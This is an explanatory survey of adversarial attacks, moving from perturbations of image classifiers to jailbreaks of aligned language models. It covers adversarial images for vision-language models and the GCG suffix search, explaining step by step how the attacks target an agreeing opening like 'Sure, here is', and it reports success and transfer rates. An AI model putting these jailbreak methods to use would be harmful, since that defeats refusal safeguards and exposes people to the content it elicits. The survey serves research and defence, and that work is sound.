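# From Image Perturbations to Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models

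## Before 2023: attacks on image classifiers and early attacks on text models

An adversarial example is an input computed to make a neural network behave wrongly. In the best-known case, changes to the pixels of a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, make an image classifier mislabel the object. Attacks on simple spam filters date from the mid-2000s, and in 2013 two groups of researchers extended them to neural networks. In 2023, others used the same methods against language models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests.

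Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. Their classifiers gave each file a score and flagged it as malicious if the score was above zero. The attack started from a malicious file and followed the gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the score changes as the input changes, until the score fell below zero. A limit on distance kept the altered file close to the original. They tested this on a detector that counted keywords in PDF files. Deleting objects can corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords, but five to ten additions got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. This was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker had full access to the model. An attacker without that access did nearly as well by training a copy of the detector on 100 samples and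 attacking the copy.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation (the change added to an ordinary input) that would make a network assign a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise so heavy that people could hardly read the images, but it fell to 0% with computed perturbations about a sixteenth of that size.

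The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were computed for, which researchers now call transfer. Examples computed for one digit classifier caused error rates of anywhere from 2% to 87% on another. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single perturbation can fool a classifier on most natural images and also transfer to other networks.

### Why tiny changes add up

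Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples with simple arithmetic. A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker can shift each value by at most ε, they raise the score most by increasing every value with a positive weight and decreasing every value with a negative weight, each by ε. Every shift then raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

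A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. If the shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and with every weight at 0.01 the typical change would be about 0.12. Under the same limit per pixel, the score can change more in larger images because more shifts are added together.

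Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is). One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way.

The attack works, but there is some evidence against the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how deep networks behave along the line from a normal image to its adversarial version and found more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it is probably only part of the reason why having many inputs helps the attacker.

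### Projected gradient descent and its bound

One large step assumes that the gradient at the start still holds at the end. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point near the original image x and repeats this update:

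xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and the attack uses only the sign of each entry. If a pixel value is more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε became 8/255.

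The problem makes no sense without a bound, because an attacker who may change anything can replace a cat with a dog, and then "dog" is the right answer. Mądry and colleagues point out that anyone allowed to move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. They used the bound as a stand-in for "a person would still see the same thing" and left better measures of similarity to future work. For Biggio and colleagues, the limit had represented the effort an attack would require. In both cases the limit also made claims testable, since others can try to refute a stated accuracy at, for example, ε = 8/255.

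To check whether PGD was strong enough to base such a test on, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They supported this with experiments rather than a proof, but it has held up fairly well.

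### Broken defences, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had gone so poorly that many researchers tried to detect the examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. For several detectors, they combined the classifier and detector into one function, with "adversarial" as an extra class, and ran an ordinary gradient attack on it. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

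One of the ten detectors caught 99% of the examples that weak attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that made no effort to avoid detection, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. The detector failed completely against an attack that took it into account. Another detector worked only because border pixels in the standard set of handwritten digits are nearly always zero. Adversarial versions disturb those pixels, and the detector was picking up the change. The signal disappeared on CIFAR-10. The best detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to use perturbations about five times larger, but they were still invisible.

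Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common cause behind many of the failures. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, excluding those with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine made the gradient unreliable, so the usual search no longer found adversarial examples even though they still existed. Some of these defences inserted a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

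Athalye and colleagues countered each trick. If a step blocks the gradient, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Using such methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

The accuracy first reported for thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, was misleading. Its inventors combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, less than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. The original results already showed a problem, because examples transferred from a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%. An attack with no access to the model should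 not beat one with full access unless the full-access attack is malfunctioning.

After this, researchers tested defences more seriously. The share of defences that faced an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the testing was still inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from the top conferences and circumvented every one using only well-known tools. The inventors of a defence had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. One of the thirteen relied on a component designed to scramble gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why that fails.

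Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen cases to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the whole field. They also acknowledged that some of the ideas might still help a little. But *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 published defences.

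### Why adversarial training held up better

The main exception was adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with their one-step attack and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbations that raise the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense and could not invalidate its claimed robustness.

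The likely reason is that nothing in the method hides the gradient. Every training step uses a fresh attack on the network's current weights, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to move the decision boundaries away from the images. This depends on the strength of the inner attack. Mądry and colleagues found that training against one-step attacks at large ε gave no robustness to PGD, because the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that one step produces. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same problem in a network trained on one-step attacks at 8/255, which had 84.89% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under a strong combination of attacks.

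Adversarial training has major drawbacks. Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps per training example, so each weight update needed about eight gradient computations instead of one. They also needed much larger networks, since small ones ended up predicting the same class for every image. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Athalye and colleagues noted that the method gives limited protection against perturbations measured differently from those used in training, and that it had proved hard to scale to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

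Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported that the best CIFAR-10 figure at that time was 71% and predicted that existing methods would level off at about 90%, even with more computing power. In its small human study, the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked images. Limiting pixel changes therefore does not always preserve what a person sees, which may make part of the remaining gap impossible to close.

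### Text cannot move by a fraction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and an attacker with access to the weights can compute a gradient for that vector. The gradient is hard to use because a token can only be replaced with another token, whereas a pixel value can change slightly, such as from 120 to 121. A small step along the gradient lands on a point that matches no token, and rounding to the nearest token often restores the original.

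Biggio and colleagues had already faced this difficulty, since keyword counts are whole numbers. They suggested choosing the allowed neighbour whose change lines up best with the gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) built a text attack on the same principle. It uses one forward and one backward pass through the model to estimate how much each possible character swap at every position would raise the loss. A search over the most promising swaps fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of articles.

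Swapping whole words was much less successful. Text has no equivalent of changing an image's pixels by 8/255, which people can't see. Replacing "good" with "bad", for example, changes what a sentence means, so a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be close in meaning and grammar to the old one, they fooled the classifier on only 2% of sentences.

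*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem by leaving the original text alone and adding a short sequence of tokens, called a trigger. The trigger did not have to make sense, and the same one worked on any input. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. Triggers computed on one model also transferred to others, and some made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text after harmless openings.

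*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted this search from attacking language models to finding out what they already know. For each position in a shared set of trigger tokens, the search uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on each resulting prompt to score it, and keeps the best. With these prompts, RoBERTa reached 91% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, with no further training.

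The direct scoring matters because a gradient describes only what happens close to the starting point, and swapping a token is a larger, discrete change. The gradient is decent for choosing which swaps to try but poor at predicting which one will work best.

### What alignment training adds

These attacks on classifiers all aimed to produce a wrong label, but conversational language models gave attackers a different target. After its initial training, a language model continues text in the style of the internet, including its abuse, and does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described a remedy in which people compare the model's outputs and further training uses their preferences as a reward signal. InstructGPT had the same architecture as its parent model, GPT-3, and differed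 only in this additional training.

Developers used the same technique to discourage harmful answers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as a model that responds helpfully to users but refuses requests that could cause harm. The 2023 papers on attacks use "aligned" in this narrow sense. Refusal is a learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as the model's other behaviours, and an attacker can look for an input that stops the model from refusing. Such an input is called a jailbreak. People had already written jailbreaks by hand, for instance by telling ChatGPT that they were researchers who needed examples of what a model should not say. At the start of 2023, it was still unclear whether a gradient search could find one automatically, because gradients are poorly suited to text.

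## June 2023: images break aligned models while text attacks fail

In June 2023, two research groups tested gradient attacks on aligned language models. Both had far more success altering images than altering text.

Carlini and colleagues first tried text attacks, mainly on Vicuna, an open chat model that its developers had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT. From those conversations, Vicuna had learned to refuse some harmful requests. The attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's message, and the attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could not change the markers that chat software places between the user's message and the model's reply. This made the task harder than in the work that introduced one of the attacks they used, where the attacker controlled all the text up to the model's first word.

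They tried two existing attacks. ARCA, published earlier in 2023, uses gradients to choose token swaps, as HotFlip did, but searches more effectively. GBDA, from 2021, adjusts probabilities over tokens instead of the tokens themselves. ARCA made Vicuna produce the phrase in 6% of cases when the added tokens came before the user's question and in 8% when they came after it. GBDA succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases.

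Vicuna's alignment explains only part of this. On a chat version of LLaMA without alignment training, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when the tokens came after the question, so alignment seemed to help Vicuna resist the attack in that setting. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded on the unaligned model only 2% of the time, less often than on Vicuna.

### Robust models or weak attacks?

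The low success rates could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find the inputs that would break it. Athalye and colleagues had faced the same ambiguity with image defences. To find out which was true of Vicuna, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution.

They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama", but if the text before it contains an open bracket, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. They picked outputs that occurred about once in a million tries and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them. Brute force had already found at least one such sequence, so an attack that failed had missed a solution known to exist.

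ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

The test used GPT-2, which is not an aligned model, and target tokens that had nothing to do with toxicity, so we can't use it to estimate how many text jailbreaks existed for Vicuna. But it does show that the failure of these attacks was very weak evidence that there were none.

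### From pixels to the first words of an answer

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, gave attackers a way around the problem. The image features of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were not yet publicly available, so Carlini and colleagues used three open systems: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker starts with an image, in this case random noise.
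2. A vision encoder, which is a network already trained on images, turns the pixels into a set of features.
3. A projection layer converts the features into vectors of the kind the language model uses for tokens. MiniGPT-4 turns each image into 32 such vectors and places them in the prompt next to the user's text.
4. The language model reads the whole prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
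5. The attacker chooses how the answer should begin and computes the loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | image, request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of that opening.
6. The gradient of the loss runs back through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels, and the attack changes the pixels to lower the loss. The weights of all three parts stay fixed.

LLaMA-Adapter differs in that it feeds the image information into the inside of the language model.

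Suppose the chosen opening has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1%. The loss is then about 13.8, and the model would produce the opening about once in a million attempts. If the attack raises each probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.3 and the opening appears 73% of the time. Targeting only the opening saves a lot of computation, because a single pass through the model scores every token in the opening. It's also enough for this test, since a reply that opens with a toxic phrase contains that phrase.

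No step in this chain requires a real token, so an image can produce vectors that lie between those of actual tokens, which text can't do. The encoder may add another weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note that encoders trained on images alone can inherit the vulnerabilities of image classifiers. Images have remained the main target since 2023. Of the 65 works whose experiments the paper catalogues, 58 involved image or video inputs.

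The attack succeeded 100% of the time on every model Carlini and colleagues tested, and the images needed only small changes. They measured each change by its ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. They describe LLaVA as "10×" more vulnerable than the others, but the averages they report for the other models are only 2.9 to 4.5 times LLaVA's.

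They conjectured that a better text attack could also make aligned models produce harmful output. The image results showed that some input vectors cause such output, and the GPT-2 tests showed that the text attacks available then missed solutions that exist. These results didn't prove the conjecture, because the vectors from an image need not match any tokens, so there might have been no text with the same effect. But the conjecture turned out to be correct the following month, when another group published GCG, a text attack.

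### One image for many requests

The attacks described so far aimed for a particular phrase. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models*, looked for a universal attack, meaning a single image that would weaken a model's refusals whatever the request. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about women, Black people and humanity in general, and computed an image that made MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce them. The attack minimises

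Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x′, no text), with every value of x′ within ε of the original image x,

where yᵢ is the i-th sentence and x′ is the altered image. They ran PGD for 5,000 steps, using eight of the sentences at a time. The text part of the prompt stayed empty, so the attack never saw a harmful request.

They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each, and judged by hand whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful. The last row is for a text attack with the same objective.

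| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Attack image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Attack image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Attack image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Attack image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
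| Attack text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The image also made the model more willing to write misleading medical advice and instructions for arson, although none of the 66 sentences dealt with either. A plausible explanation is that the image makes the model continue as if the conversation were already abusive, and refusals are rare in such conversations. But the model still wrote a friendly message when asked to congratulate a friend on a thesis defence, so it hadn't become hostile in general.

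With a harmless image, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful replies to about half of the requests about violence or crime, so the image with ε = 16/255 raised an already high rate by 30 percentage points. The figures for hostility to humanity are noisy. Judging by the percentages, that category had only three requests, or 30 replies per image, which may be why the rate falls from 73.3% to 53.3% when the attacker may alter the image more.

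### The same attack through text

Qi and colleagues also ran the attack with 32 text tokens in place of the image's 32 vectors. They kept the same sentences, loss and number of steps, and searched for the tokens with an improved version of HotFlip. The text attack took about 12 times as much computing as the image attack and never got the loss as low, even when the image was limited to ε = 16/255. In the human evaluation, it did worse than that limited image in three of the four categories. On violence or crime, the model refused more often under the text attack than with no attack.

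One reason they gave was that there are far more possible images than texts. Each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image has 256 levels, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷, possible images. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are only 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words. Even if each pixel value can change by at most ε = 16/255, it can take up to 33 levels, which allows more than 10²²⁸⁰⁰⁰ images.

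I don't think these counts explain much by themselves. In the GPT-2 tests, solutions of 20 tokens or fewer existed and ARCA still missed most of them, so the number of possible texts was not the obstacle there. The greater advantage of images is probably that a gradient can guide the search step by step.

### What the success rates measure

Carlini and colleagues measured their 100% success rate with a simple word search, which counted a reply as toxic if it contained the target phrase anywhere. In one of the text experiments, Vicuna swore at the user, said it was kidding and offered to help, and the test counted that as a success. They found fewer than ten such cases among the replies they inspected, so such miscounts were probably rare for swearing. But the rate doesn't measure how often an image could get useful help with something dangerous. They got a model to answer a question about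 getting away with murder, and described its advice as "rather poor".

Qi and colleagues had people judge the replies, which is closer to what matters, but they acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for doing so. Automated judges gave very different rates of harmful replies, even without an attack. On 1,000 prompts from an earlier effort to provoke harmful replies, paired with a harmless image, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's replies, while a model trained on human preferences gave 36.3% a low score. With the attack image at ε = 32/255, both rates rose, to 24.7% and 56.5%.

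The models were also small and, in most cases, weakly aligned. MiniGPT-4's language model had 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna's refusals came from imitating ChatGPT's conversations rather than from training on human preferences. The best evidence against this objection is a version of LLaVA that Qi and colleagues built on Llama 2 Chat, which had been trained on human preferences. Qi and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed to preserve its alignment. On 1,225 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, 9.2% of the model's replies were toxic according to an automated classifier when the prompts came with a harmless image. With an attack image, this rose to as much as 52.3%.

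All of these attacks needed the model's weights. Attackers can get the weights of open models, and anyone who runs such a model can also remove protections outside it, such as the image-cleaning step that Qi and colleagues tried. If a commercial model's weights are secret, attackers would have to compute an image on a different model and have it work on the commercial one.

### Do image jailbreaks transfer?

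Qi and colleagues tested whether adversarial images transfer among MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, using the same prompts and automated classifier. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate of toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5%, and one computed on InstructBLIP raised LLaVA's from 9.2% to 20.6%. But these figures come from the most effective of four images for each pair of models, and 7 of the 24 transfers left the target less toxic than a harmless image did. The largest increase was between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use versions of Vicuna and the same type of vision encoder.

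In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, on more than 40 open models, and found almost no transfer. Their images always jailbroke the model they were computed on, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared its vision encoder or language model. An image computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the others.

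An image computed on a single model transferred only partially, and only to near-identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one received extra training data, an image computed on the first raised the second's score for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the model used to compute the image was about 87.5%. Further training weakened the effect even when it used the same data. Images computed on eight close relatives of a target together transferred strongly, except to a model whose developers had trained the connection between encoder and language model in a separate first stage.

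Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that image attacks may be less likely to transfer because there are so many possible images. That freedom makes the attacks easy, but it also means the search can easily find an image that exploits only quirks of the attacked models. This would fit their finding that jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one.

Their standard for success was stricter than that of Qi and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus had to judge a reply both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, and they compared each attack image with the harmless image it started from. An attack can increase toxic language without meeting that standard, so the two results don't really conflict. The comparison with a harmless image matters because, when they checked another research group's example of successful transfer, the target model gave nearly the same harmful answer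 with no image at all.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report much stronger transfer with an attack called UltraBreak. They computed a single image using one open model and tested it on five other open models and three commercial ones. They also re-ran Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack. The table shows average success rates, as scored by a judge model, on models other than the one used to compute the image.

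| Test | No attack | 2023 image attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, open models | 40.57% | 41.46% | 71.05% |
| AdvBench, open models | 5.96% | 5.61% | 52.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench, open models | 35.10% | 28.16% | 58.50% |
| Mixed requests, commercial models | 20.00% | 11.48% | 32.26% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the models and the scoring differ. But the 2023 attack barely transferred here either, so looser scoring probably doesn't explain UltraBreak's success. Schaeffer and colleagues had also said that they were not claiming transfer was impossible, and that computing the images differently might change the result.

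Part of UltraBreak's gain comes from the wording of the request, which the attack changes along with the image. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of the wording alone on four of the open models. On AdvBench, the new wording without the image succeeded 25.48% of the time, compared with about 6% for the original requests, and adding the image raised this to 57.64%. On SafeBench, the wording made no difference on average and the image added 31 percentage points. The image therefore added a little over 30 points on both tests, far more than earlier image attacks achieved.

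The evidence on commercial models is thinner. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, all small models rather than their developers' strongest, and left out the most harmful requests. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points on average. Judging by the percentages, they tested each model on about 50 requests, so UltraBreak succeeded on roughly six more requests per model.

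## July 2023: a gradient search that works on text

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the text attack that confirmed Carlini and colleagues' conjecture. The attack adds a 20-token suffix to the user's unchanged request. It has three parts: a target that covers only the opening of the answer, a gradient-guided search over token swaps, and a way to optimise one suffix for many requests and models at once. Similar versions of all three already existed. Zou and colleagues named the search Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and researchers now often use that name for the whole attack.

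### Aiming for the opening of the answer

The target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. If the tokens of this opening are y₁, y₂ and so on, the search minimises

L = −log p(opening | request, suffix) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | request, suffix, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Carlini and colleagues had used the same kind of loss for images. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix fitted to one of them would be of little use for other requests. The opening is usually enough, since a model that begins by agreeing tends to go on and answer. But "Sure" alone is too short a target for text, because a suffix could make that word likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Repeating the request in the target prevents this.

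According to Liu, Xie and colleagues' *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), the first token of the opening is the hardest to obtain. They searched first for a suffix that produces that token, then for one that produces the whole opening. With the same total number of steps, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 19.5% to 39.0%. The improvement makes sense if the first token largely determines whether the model agrees or refuses.

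### One step of the search

Like AutoPrompt, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss, and then runs the model to check the promising ones. One step works like this:

1. A forward and a backward pass through the model produce the estimates for all 20 positions.
2. At each position, the search keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
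3. It draws 512 of these at random. Each one gives a candidate suffix that differs from the current suffix in one token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 candidates and computes their true losses.
5. The candidate with the lowest true loss becomes the new suffix.

An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose the current suffix has a loss of 2.00, which means the model gives the target opening a probability of about 14%. The search is considering three swaps.

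| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 2.15 | 12% |
| B | 1.40 | 1.60 | 20% |
| C | 1.70 | 1.85 | 16% |

The gradient ranks A first, but A makes the suffix worse. A search that relied on the gradient alone would choose A, while GCG tests all three and keeps B.

GCG evaluates 512 candidates at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so testing every possible single-token swap in a 20-token suffix would take about 640,000 evaluations for one step, more than the entire GCG run.

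At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests swaps only there, so if it picks position 12 when the most useful swap is at position 7, it will miss that swap. GCG draws its candidates from all 20 positions. This is the only important change to the search, and it doesn't increase the number of evaluations per step.

It's less clear how much the gradient contributes. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. They compared the usual gradient-guided search with one that proposed swaps at random and checked them in the same way. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The comparison covered only one model and two groups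 of tasks, so it doesn't settle the question for jailbreaks, but it suggests that much of the search's success comes from checking the swaps exactly.

### One suffix for many requests

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests and choose the swap that gives the lowest total. They start with one request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them. They can add losses from several models in the same way. The computation grows quickly because the search must test every candidate on every request included so far. With 25 requests, 500 steps can take up to 6.4 million evaluations on a single model.

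They tested the attack on AdvBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the model must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt, which had the same target and the same number of candidates per step.

| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
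| Exact harmful strings | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Requests, a separate suffix for each | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Requests, a separate suffix for each | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Held-out requests, one suffix for all | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| Held-out requests, one suffix for all | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, was about as good as GCG at getting the model to comply with requests. A better search therefore can't be the main reason this attack worked on Vicuna when those of Carlini and colleagues had mostly failed. The task probably mattered more. Carlini and colleagues tried to make the model insert a particular toxic phrase into its reply, whereas here the model only had to agree to a request already in the prompt. GCG's improved search did make a big difference on the harder tests,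 which were eliciting exact strings and attacking Llama 2.

The universal suffix for Llama 2 also succeeded more often than the suffixes computed for single requests, at 84% compared with 56%. It had the benefit of many more evaluations. A suffix that has to work on many requests may also be less able to rely on the quirks of any one request.

The 84% probably overstates how general the suffix was, because the held-out requests resembled the ones used to compute it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of the AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb". On the later HarmBench benchmark, a single GCG suffix for Llama 2 succeeded on 19.5% of the test requests, the figure Liu and colleagues started from. HarmBench also used a different judge, a trained classifier, so the difference in requests may not explain the whole gap.

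### Transfer to commercial models

Suffixes computed on small open models also worked on commercial ones, the result that drew the most attention. Zou and colleagues computed two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, then joined the three to make a fourth. They tried the suffixes on 388 new requests.

| Target model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of the four suffixes |
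|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. The results for PaLM-2, a Google model, aren't directly comparable with the others. Its answers varied from one attempt to the next, so Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. With four suffixes, that allowed up to 32 tries per request, compared with four for the GPT and Claude models.

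Meade and colleagues found transfer to be much less consistent. They computed new suffixes on the same combinations of open models and tested them on 13 open models. The suffixes did not raise the average rate of harmful replies on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling. Developers had trained all three on preferences between answers, but had trained Vicuna only to imitate ChatGPT. Suffixes computed on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat didn't work even on the 13B version.

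Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 in the meantime.

### Why some suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, was a partial copy of it. Researchers already knew that image attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM-2.

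In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea directly. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different model family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's refusals, they mixed in some of its own refusals of harmful requests. Attacks computed on the student after this training worked better on the teacher than attacks computed before it. The student had never seen how the teacher responded to a harmful request, so it can't simply have copied the teacher's weaknesses in refusing.

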